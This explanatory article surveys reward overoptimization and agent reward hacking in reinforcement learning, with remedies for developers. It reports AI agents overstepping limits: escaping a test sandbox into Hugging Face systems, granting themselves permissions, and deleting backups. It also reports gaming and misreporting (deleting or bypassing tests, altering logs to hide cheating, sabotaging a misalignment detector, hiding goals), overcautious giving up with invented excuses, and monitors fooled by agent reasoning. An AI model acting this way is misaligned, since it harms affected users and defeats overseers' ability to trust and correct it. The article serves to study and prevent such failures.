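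*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the finding to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold score, the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Neither removing the reward model nor correcting for response length prevented overoptimization.

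### Evidence that checkers weaken

Recent studies report three large declines, but only two of them come from reinforcement learning runs.

| Checker | What changed | Measured during reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak rubric judge, medical questions | Wrongly credited share of new criteria rose from 39% to 65% | Yes |
| AI judge without reference answers, mathematics | Share of wrong answers rejected fell from 68% to 17% | No; one judge scored two existing models |
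| Majority vote among the policy's own answers | Share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% | Yes |

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the rubric judge. Every 25 updates, they took the criteria that the judge had begun to credit since the previous check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three frontier models on their panel rejected. On science questions, the share rose from 63 to 75 percent. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine, with no upward trend. The share also rose in medical runs that trained 14- and 32-billion-parameter models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

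These figures don't necessarily mean that the judge became less accurate on any particular kind of answer. As a policy runs out of real improvements to make, the judge's mistakes account for more of the additional credit it gives. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training, which suggests that the policy was producing more of the answers that the judge had always misjudged.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had models judge one another's answers without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. In the second case, J = 1 − a − b can't exceed 0.17, even if the judge accepts every correct answer. Using a better judge also helped less when the models being judged were stronger. Weaker models often contradict themselves, which is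 easy to spot, while a stronger model's early mistake tends to lead to a consistent but wrong solution. A policy that improves during training may become harder to judge for the same reason, but this experiment didn't train one.

In majority-vote training, the policy answers each problem several times and the checker rewards the most common answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way. The model at first matched a copy trained on correct answers, but then its test scores fell while the reward kept rising. The 80 and 48 percent in the table are Gupta and Joshi's figures for one run, in which the decline took about 260 updates.

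A wrong majority answer does limited harm early in training. If two of eight attempts share a wrong answer and the other six each give a different wrong answer, six of the eight rewards are correct. But training makes the shared answer more common, and once all eight attempts give it, all eight rewards are wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 37 percent of majority answers were correct at the start, but 92 percent of rewards were. Changing the training settings, including the KL penalty, mostly changed when training collapsed. Even with the most stable settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

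Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has directly measured such a decline in checkers that compare answers with a trusted reference during reinforcement learning. They also found no training studies of the checkers used for agent tasks, so the size of the problem is unknown for long episodes with tools.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Added cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on KL divergence | Very little | Small changes in behaviour that earn large false rewards |
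| Ensemble of reward models | Training and running several models | Errors that all the models share |
| Fresh labels on current outputs | Raters' time in every round | Errors that the raters also make |
| Reweighting old labels | Retraining the reward model | Kinds of output missing from the old data |
| Retraining on automatic labels | Retraining, plus new samples | The labels may repeat the old model's errors |
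| Outside checks on a small share | Some trusted labels | Rare tricks, and work that nobody can check |
| Early stopping | Regular trusted scores | It gives up any further improvement |

### KL limits and heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to outputs that the reward model can score accurately. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like early stopping. Quality at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

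*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit can fail completely when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. A policy can then behave almost exactly like the starting model but occasionally produce an output with an enormous false reward.

Suppose that under the starting policy, the probability of an error of at least x is 1/x³. Raising that probability to 1/x adds at least 1 to the average reward, at the following cost:

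| Error size x | Probability before | Probability after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in a million | 0.00003 nats |

Larger errors reduce the KL divergence needed for the same gain, so even a strict KL limit does not cap the false reward. The quality of the work need not improve at all. If the probability of a large error instead fell as e^(−x), the KL divergence needed for this change would rise towards 1 nat as x grew.

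If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty can raise quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward errors are probably not independent of quality. The two open reward models they examined both looked light-tailed on the whole. For one of them, they searched for the highest-scoring text they could find. Using that text in 1 percent of responses would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03.

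A bounded reward also rules out this failure. Pass-or-fail tests and rubric scores between 0 and 1 can't give an enormous reward, but simulated profit might. GRPO may be less vulnerable than the theorem suggests, because dividing by the group's standard deviation limits any advantage in a group of eight to 2.65, however large the reward.

Even with a bounded reward, a KL limit can allow serious cheating, because KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of outputs have changed and doesn't measure how much harm those outputs do. If a coding agent starts out deleting a failing test in one of every 10,000 episodes, raising this to half of all episodes takes as little as 3.9 nats of KL divergence, less than the 6.25 nats at the peak of the best-of-n example.

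### Ensembles and new labels

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, which developers train with different random seeds or on different parts of the data. It then uses the lowest score, or subtracts a penalty when the models disagree. If three models give a sound briefing 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and a padded one 1.5, 1.4 and 0.2, the average favours the padded briefing but the lowest score favours the sound one. If all three had learned from the same raters to overrate length, even the lowest score would favour the padded briefing. According to the title of a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Moya and colleagues cite, such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

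Fresh labels address the shift more directly, because raters compare what the policy writes now. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If developers divide a run of total distance d into k equal rounds and fit a new reward model for each, the final quality rises by

B d log k

With A = 1 and B = 0.4, a single round peaks at d = 4.48 with a quality of 1.79. Splitting that distance into two rounds would add 1.24. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes A and B stay the same in every round. The curve is also unreliable for very short distances, so the gain cannot keep growing with k. Relabelling leaves A unchanged in this calculation, so losses from noise remain. And if the policy has learned to mislead the raters, fresh labels will train the new reward model to reward misleading work.

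### Reusing old labels

Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct for the shift without collecting new labels. They refit the reward model to the old comparisons, but give more weight to those the current policy is more likely to produce. For each of the two responses in a comparison, they divide its probability under the current policy by its probability under the starting policy, then multiply the two ratios to get the comparison's weight. If the preferred response has become three times as likely and the other half as likely, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5.

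The weights can become extreme for long responses. If each of 200 tokens becomes 5 percent more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times more likely, and a few comparisons can dominate the fit. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 17,000 into 1.01. This stabilises the fit but removes most of the correction. If the old data contain no judgments about forty-source briefings, reweighting can't add them.

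On a summarization task, a gold model rated their policy's summaries above the reference summaries 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for ordinary PPO (both averaged over three seeds). Much of the gain may come from another change they made, which was to measure the KL penalty from the latest policy after each refit instead of from the starting model. In a comparison with one seed, PPO scored 59.6 percent, PPO with only the new KL reference scored 67.5 percent, and the full method scored 71.7 percent.

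They also tested an earlier method that has the current policy generate new responses, labels them automatically and retrains the reward model on them. It averaged 57.1 percent on the same task, below ordinary PPO, although its results varied widely between seeds. In two chatbot tests, it scored slightly above PPO with one model (23.6 against 21.3 percent) and below it with another (60.8 against 66.1 percent). New responses seem to be of limited use without new information about their quality.

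### Outside checks and early stopping

A small number of trusted labels can supply that information. Gupta and Joshi report that correct labels for 20 percent of problems kept majority-vote training from collapsing when they targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random. In another study, a formal proof had to confirm the majority answer. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on correct answers.

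Early stopping needs a trusted score because the training reward may not fall when the policy gets worse. Trained with the weak medical judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' policy scored highest on HealthBench at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. In all four of their main runs, the training reward was highest at or near the end.

They propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt. A program then computes how likely the same policy would be to write them without the rubric:

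gap = log P(response | question) − log P(response | question, rubric)

The program averages this over tokens and responses. The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write as if it had the rubric. In all four runs, the gap peaked within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score.

This gap can't reveal what a rubric leaves out. With the strong medical judge, it kept improving to the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Because the gap is computed from the policy's own probabilities, Moya and colleagues' proof about training records applies to it, so it can't guarantee detection. It is still useful for deciding when to run a trusted check.

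### A relabelling schedule and a stopping rule

Developers can use a short pilot run to decide how often to relabel. In the pilot, they train against the first reward model without collecting new labels, and use trusted comparisons to find the distance d at which quality stops rising. In the main run, they relabel each time the policy has moved half that distance. On the reinforcement learning curve, half the distance gives 85 percent of the maximum gain, so refitting before the peak loses little.

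Suppose quality peaks at update 400 in the pilot. Without a KL penalty, half the distance is about 200 updates.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every 50 updates | Collect 400 blind comparisons between the current checkpoint and the best saved one, on prompts kept out of training |
| Every 200 updates | Collect 2,000 comparisons between current outputs, add them to the older data and refit the reward model |
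| After each refit | Test the reward model on 400 further comparisons of current outputs, and measure any KL penalty from the current policy |

Gao and colleagues' reward models learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, although a model that also trains on older comparisons may need fewer new ones. Relabelling too often can also hurt. Ackermann and colleagues got better results by refitting every 100,000 training samples than every 10,000. They suspect this is because they reset the model PPO uses to estimate the baseline at each refit, and it needs time to become accurate. GRPO has no such model, so it may tolerate shorter rounds.

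The comparisons made every 50 updates also determine when to stop. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 2.5 points, so 55 or 45 percent is two standard errors from a tie.

| Current checkpoint's win rate | Action |
|---|---|
| 55% or more | Save it as the new best and continue |
| Between 45% and 55% | Continue, but stop after three such results in a row |
| 45% or less | Return to the best checkpoint and relabel; if this happens again, end the run |

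When the run ends, the developers keep the best saved checkpoint, regardless of the reward the latest one earns. A policy that is really improving should move further ahead of the saved checkpoint at each check, so three inconclusive results suggest that progress has stopped or become very slow. These numbers are starting points for developers to adjust to their own task.

A run of 600 updates would need 4,800 comparisons for the regular checks and another 4,800 for relabelling at updates 200 and 400. At three minutes each, these would take 480 hours. A panel of stronger models could make most of the comparisons while experts recheck a random sample, but the sample would have to be large enough for them to catch work that fools the panel.

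A test suite has no preference labels to refresh, so at the same points in the run, developers can instead repeat its audit on the policy's current attempts.

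## Running long tasks without rewarding shortcuts

A test suite or judge usually scores only an agent's final result. That result covers nearly everything the agent did to give a short answer, but on a long task the agent may also read private files or delete another team's data without affecting the result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on how to divide a reward among an agent's actions, a problem called *credit assignment*. In one software-repair setup in the survey, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Episodes in which an agent operates a desktop computer can reach a million tokens.

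### One harmful step in a rewarded episode

Suppose a company asks an agent to upgrade its invoicing software. The reward is 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they fail. At step 212 of 500, the disk is full, and the agent makes room by deleting another team's only backups. The tests pass at the end, so the agent still receives a reward of 1.

If four of the eight attempts in the group pass, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +1. GRPO applies this value to all 500 steps, so the deletion gets the same credit as the step that completed the upgrade. In a failed attempt, a careful step such as asking for more disk space gets −1. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes both errors as typical of long tasks, where training reinforces useless steps in successful attempts and suppresses useful ones in failed attempts.

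Many of these errors cancel out over enough episodes. A step that has no effect on the tests occurs about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, so its average credit is close to zero. But deleting the backups does affect the tests. Suppose attempts pass 70 percent of the time when the agent deletes them and 40 percent of the time when it looks for space elsewhere. Deletion then receives more credit on average, however many episodes the developers collect.

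Scoring each step separately doesn't help either. If the score is the change in the estimated chance of success, the deletion raises that chance from 0.4 to 0.7 and gets +0.3. A more accurate estimate would only reward the deletion more reliably. Better credit assignment reduces noise, but the reward still doesn't account for the lost backups.

Reviewers could supply that information by cancelling the reward whenever they catch the deletion. If they catch a fraction d of deletions, deleting earns 0.7(1 − d) on average, which is below 0.4 only when d exceeds 43 percent. If they review only 2 percent of episodes, deleting still earns about 0.69. Reviewing a small sample can therefore reveal a fault for developers to fix, but it can't remove the incentive to delete. A program that compares the files before and after every episode could remove it, at least for the folders it checks.

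### Few signals at a high price

Eight attempts of 500 steps contain 4,000 actions but yield only eight pass-or-fail rewards, and each reward takes a long time to produce. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that, with responses limited to 16,000 tokens, generating attempts took 84 percent of reinforcement learning time for a code model and 91 percent for a mathematics model. The share exceeded 95 percent with limits of 32,000 tokens or more.

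Agents also succeed less often on long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each stage of a task right 80 percent of the time. With five stages, it completes the task in 33 percent of attempts, and 96 percent of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. With 20 stages, it completes the task in 1.2 percent of attempts, and only 9 percent of groups contain a success. In the other groups, every reward is zero and the agent learns nothing. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) derives the general result that, when the only reward comes at the end, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the task.

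This scarcity favours cheating. A cheat that works one time in ten would pass the 20-stage task almost nine times as often as honest work.

Developers can start with short tasks and gradually lengthen them. In the simplified model that *h1* (2025) analyses, this takes exponentially fewer attempts than training on full-length tasks from the start. *Progressive Point Matching* instead constructs intermediate points from information that the policy does not have, and rewards progress at those points. Intermediate rewards provide more feedback, but developers then have more checkers to audit.

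### Dividing the credit more finely

In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) let the agent help assign credit. When the record of a search task grew too long, the agent wrote a summary and cited the earlier turns that had supplied critical evidence. Training then gave those turns extra credit if the attempt succeeded.

An agent could game this by citing every turn, so the method also compares attempts at the same task. A cited turn in a successful attempt gets the largest boost if at least two successful attempts cite a similar turn and no failed attempt does. It loses the boost if a failed attempt cites a similar turn. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, the method beat the best competing training method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set had only 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about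 seven questions.

This method would not discourage the deletion in the invoicing task. The weights change the size of an advantage but never its sign, so the deletion would still get positive credit in a passing attempt. If two passing attempts cited the deletion and no failing one did, it would get the largest boost.

Step-level estimates can also be wrong, because what happens after a step depends partly on later actions and the environment. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore relies less on a step's own score when later randomness explains most of the variation in results. Zhang's survey proves that a text log may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. If an agent restarts a server exactly when some condition missing from the log holds, nobody can separate the effect of restarting from the effect of the condition. The only way to settle the question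 is to try both actions from the same restored state, where the environment allows it.

PURE, a method the survey also describes, values each point in a chain of reasoning by the worst step still to come instead of the sum of later steps. Suppose a judge scores 499 steps in the invoicing task at 0.9 and the deletion at 0. The average is still 0.898, but the minimum is 0. This works only if the judge recognises the harm, and a single wrong zero also gives a harmless episode a minimum of 0. If each step has a 0.1 percent chance of a wrong zero, 39 percent of harmless 500-step episodes would contain at least one.

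### What OpenAI found in its training runs

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI then reviewed millions of past episodes from training and testing, and published its findings in August in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

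Some training episodes rewarded agents for going outside the limits of their task. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it exactly and was rewarded. Another had to publish a post on a simulated social media site with a specified update time, although the interface had no way to set one. The agent gave itself computer permissions that the task had not granted, changed the time and was also rewarded.

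OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs behind the models in the incident. Most of it was finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. In one of these runs, agents also probed the surrounding infrastructure increasingly often, particularly when the tools they expected were missing or broken. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, so it did not show the sharp rise in more serious ones, such as those sharing data the agents were not meant to share.

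We would expect these increases if rewards reinforced this behaviour, but a more capable agent, or a later mix of tasks with more faults, could also cause them.

In the cybersecurity test, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer.

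These findings overlap, because agents tend to spend longer on tasks they cannot solve. An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible, although the test's creators had said that some might be. Still, an agent that keeps working after it runs out of legitimate ideas can only try illegitimate ones, and in training it is rewarded for any that succeed.

### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic reported similar problems in the same month. In February 2026, during reinforcement learning for its Mythos Preview model, it noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had picked up the habit in environments whose instructions did mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn more of the honesty reward. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before these habits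 appeared, and changed the environments so that the model would not learn them again.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated reviews flagged suspect ones, but a person had to decide each case, and faults accumulated faster than staff could fix them. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process, required environments and rewards to follow an agreed specification, and recertified every repaired environment before returning it to training.

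During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix for faults including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. The figure counts environments rather than episodes, so it doesn't measure what share of training rewarded bad behaviour.

Under the new process, human reviewers dismissed some correct alarms as false, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing an alarm. It believes that environments that allow cheating, or that are impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. To test this, it deliberately trained a model on real environments with known loopholes, and the results support that belief.

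### A procedure for long tasks

Both accounts point to the same precautions, none of which is sufficient alone.

| Step | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that each task is solvable | Writing a solution and rerunning it | Tools that break later; illegitimate routes to the same result |
| State the scope | A few lines per task | Agents that notice a limit and argue their way around it |
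| Keep answers and scoring code out of reach | Engineering work; more restricted tools | Answers the model remembers; routes nobody considered |
| Review transcripts by sample and by alarm | Readers' time and model calls | Rare behaviour in samples; unfamiliar behaviour in alarms |
| Recertify changed environments | A delay to every change | Faults that the certification does not test for |
| Save checkpoints for rollback | Storage, and any training discarded | Habits older than the last clean checkpoint |

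**Solvability.** Developers should run a reference solution in the training environment, with the agent's own tools and permissions, and confirm that it earns the reward, because a solution that works on an engineer's laptop may fail there. They should repeat this check during the run, since OpenAI found that unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to keep every task solvable at large scale. If the reference solution fails, they should remove the task from the training mix until someone fixes it.

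**Scope.** For the invoicing task, the instructions could include: "Change only files in the invoicing folder. If you need more disk space, stop and report it." Such wording can have a large effect. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's production system prompt and surrounding software reduced agents' tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure more than 100-fold, compared with the lighter prompts it uses for testing research models. The experiments changed the prompt and software together, so the prompt may account for only part of the reduction.

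Agents can also understand a limit and still break it. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of security incidents found that in roughly 2 to 4 percent of training episodes across five models, the model recognised a constraint, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion and violated the constraint. For Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, the most common pattern, at 42 percent of these episodes, was deciding that the tests would not check for the violation. If such episodes earn rewards, training reinforces breaking the written instruction.

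**Answers and scoring code.** Scoring is safest on a separate machine after the episode ends, using a copy of the work that the agent can no longer change. Developers should also remove reference solutions from the project's history. They should store the episode's log outside the environment, because some of the models OpenAI studied tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. Components that many tasks share deserve the most attention. In a run OpenAI described in 2025, an agent discovered two hacks that affected nearly all of its training environments.

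Reviewing a random sample of transcripts finds common problems but often misses rare ones. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. A random sample of 300 episodes has a 7 percent chance of including at least one such case, and raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 12,000 episodes. The cases were concentrated in certain computer-use tasks, some of which could not be solved in the intended way, so sampling each family of tasks separately would find them sooner.

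Alarms can cover every episode. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that matched. The search found the four security incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier, quicker search had missed one of the four because it did not cover a set of transcripts with internet access.

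A model that monitors transcripts can also be misled by the agent's reasoning. In the most serious incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of the actions because it accepted the agent's reasoning that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50 percent when Anthropic removed the reasoning. In another incident, however, only the reasoning revealed the harm, so developers should run such a monitor both with and without it. Both companies try to keep the reasoning away from the graders that set rewards, because penalising what a model writes there may teach it to hide its intentions. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that both have accidentally let graders score the reasoning, Anthropic in 8 percent of training episodes for three models.

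One reason reviewers dismiss true alarms may be that most alarms are false. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 episodes are bad, and that an alarm catches 90 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of the good ones. Reviewers then receive 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, and can easily come to expect the next alarm to be false. Developers can measure this by planting known bad transcripts in the queue and counting how many the reviewers dismiss. They can also change what reviewers do when they are unsure. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

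Using alarms as a penalty in training is riskier, because the policy may learn to avoid triggering the alarm without giving up the behaviour. Anthropic built a classifier to stop agents from probing their training environments, and modified it to avoid rewarding evasion.

Any change to a task's tools, permissions, data or scoring code can create a new fault, so developers should repeat the solvability test and the checker's audit after each change. To limit the delay, they can automate both checks and reserve human review for changes to permissions or scoring. When a shared component changes, they also need to repeat the checks in the environments that depend on it, even if nobody edited the tasks.

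If developers save a checkpoint every 12 hours and need two days to confirm a problem, rolling back loses up to two and a half days of training. Restarting from a clean checkpoint without repairing the environment would teach the model the same misbehaviour again. Developers should also remove the discarded episodes from any data they plan to use for imitation. Deciding beforehand what level of misbehaviour will stop a run also helps. OpenAI plans thresholds that separate cases requiring immediate containment from those it can correct during training or before the next run.

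### Persistence and restraint

Developers want an agent to keep trying after a failed command, but to stop when the only remaining options are forbidden. If every training task is solvable and only solutions earn rewards, the agent is never rewarded for stopping and gets no practice at recognising when it should.

Anthropic built training environments by taking ordinary tasks and adding a legitimate obstacle that made them impossible, then rewarded the agent only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It trained one model of Mythos 5 with early versions of these environments and another without them. Weak evidence suggested that the environments made the model lazier. Employees found the model trained without them much more usable, and Anthropic released that one, although it scored slightly worse on alignment tests.

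Anthropic now considers removing the environments a mistake and no longer believes they were particularly responsible for the laziness. The original comparison couldn't isolate the effect of removing them, because the released version also had a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, which may have made it more pleasant to use. In a later experiment, Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint in the middle of the original run, with a wider range of alignment environments. In simulated tests, it scored models from 1 to 10 on how far they reasoned their way past limits and evidence, where lower is better. The average was about 5.2 at the checkpoint, 2.8 after the additional alignment training and 4.1 for the released model.

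However, the concern about laziness was reasonable. Suppose 10 percent of tasks are impossible, the agent can't tell which, and it earns 1 for solving a task or for stopping on an impossible one. If it can solve half of the solvable tasks, it earns 0.45 on average by continuing and only 0.10 by stopping at once. But if it can solve only 5 percent of them, continuing earns 0.045, less than half of what it earns by giving up immediately. Among the Mythos 5 training episodes that Anthropic flagged for convenient reasoning, the model invented an excuse to give up in 19 percent.

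Developers can reduce this incentive by rewarding a stop only if the agent identifies the real obstacle, so that giving up immediately earns nothing. For the invoicing task, the agent would have to report that the disk is full and that it lacks permission to free more space. It should also practise on the same task with enough disk space, where only a finished upgrade earns the reward. Otherwise it may learn to stop whenever it recognises that kind of task.

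### A clever shortcut or a cheat

OpenAI notes that developers often want an agent to find hidden efficiencies, which makes it hard to separate these from unwanted shortcuts in training. For example, looking through a project's version history is good practice for an engineer fixing a bug. But if the task is meant to train an agent to find bugs, and the history contains the answer, searching the history defeats the task's purpose.

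One way to check whether an agent took a shortcut is to move or change whatever it may have exploited and rerun its method. A faster algorithm still works if the scoring code moves to another machine or the test inputs change, but copied answers stop working.

The test doesn't catch every unacceptable method. Deleting the backups would free up disk space whatever the tests contained, and the agent that changed a post's update time produced exactly the result it was asked for. Both actions are unacceptable because the agent didn't have permission to take them. Reviewers therefore also have to ask whether the agent had permission for each consequential action, and whether the person who set the task would still accept the result after learning how the agent got it.

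The answers depend on the instructions, and reviewers may disagree when the instructions don't cover the question. Developers can leave a disputed episode out of the update, so that training neither rewards nor penalises the method, and then rewrite the scope to settle the question. Leaving out too many episodes would waste attempts that took substantial resources to run. If the disputed episodes are mostly successes on hard tasks, the agent would also lose some of its rarest learning signals.

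## What rewarded cheating teaches the agent about other situations

Suppose the agent upgrading the invoicing software discovers that it can pass the tests by making the program exit before any of them run. Rewarding this will probably make the agent try it again on similar tasks. But the training update also changes parameters that the model uses to answer medical questions and handle email, so its behaviour there may change too. One policy might have learned only this trick, while another looks for anything that will raise its score, and a third has become generally willing to deceive people. All three earn the same reward on the invoicing task, so developers have to look at the agent's behaviour on other tasks to find out which policy it has learned.

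### How a reward for nerdiness spread goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case that the company traced in unusual detail. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked for verbal habits and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent.

Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. But OpenAI also compared training outputs for the same task, and in 76.2 percent of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher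 scores to outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to those that didn't.

This reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, but during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. For example, if mentions tripled from 3 to 9 per 100 responses with the instructions, they might triple from 3 to 9 per 10,000 without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. Two matching curves from one run can't rule out another cause that affected both, but OpenAI had found a reward that favoured the words and no comparable alternative explanation.

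The habit also spread through outputs reused as training data. GPT-5.5's imitation data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and unusually many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

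*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that small open models that learned reward hacking also did it in unfamiliar domains. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that reward-hacking skills can also be taught to other models.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Narrow training can also produce behaviour much worse than anything in the training data, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers first found it in models that had learned by imitation to write insecure code without warning the user. Those models also lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

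In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that reward hacking could have the same effect. They first taught a pretrained model some ways to cheat, either through hints in its prompt or through extra training on synthetic documents. The cheats included exiting before the tests ran and creating an object that compared as equal to any expected answer. The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning in real programming environments where these cheats worked, and tested it on unrelated tasks.

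When the model learned to cheat, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. When asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that it should hide them and then gave a harmless answer, although nobody had trained or instructed it to deceive. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

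The researchers then tried to correct the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Afterwards it behaved well in chat but was still misaligned in programming work. This is another example of the generalization problem, since rewards for good behaviour in chat don't determine what the model does as an agent. Good results on a chat test are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in other work.

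Dubiński and colleagues reproduced a similar gap with imitation training. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After all 10,000, misaligned answers almost disappeared in ordinary conversation, but 0.41 percent of answers were still misaligned when the prompt asked for a Python string. The gap was much larger when they mixed the two kinds of data in a single training set. With 20 percent insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of answers in ordinary conversation were misaligned, compared with 22.3 percent when the prompt resembled a coding task.

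### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have found that models readily learn to cheat, but they disagree about whether broader misalignment follows. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, March 2026). With hints in the prompt, all four learned to cheat under most training settings, even though the prompt told them not to. With documents instead of hints, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat.

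Misalignment was much less consistent than in Anthropic's study. In the worst run that used documents alone, the misalignment rate averaged 12.8 percent across the tests, mostly because of one scenario in which a trading assistant could invent a legal violation by a human colleague so that the firm would expand the assistant's role. It did so 65 percent of the time. The documents alone also made two models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, so cheating didn't cause all of the misalignment. Golechha and colleagues used a stricter judge than the original, which had sometimes counted gibberish or confusion from open models as misaligned.

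In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a varied set of coding environments without giving them hints or documents. Both models learned to cheat during training. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more often in new environments, but their scores on Anthropic's misalignment tests stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

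*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) provides a clearer replication, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Misalignment rose when the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat.

| Study | Models | Source of the cheats | Misalignment beyond cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Claude | Hints or documents | Strong and consistent |
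| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Hints or documents | Some, mostly in two tests |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B | The models' own exploration | Almost none |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Hints | Clear increase |

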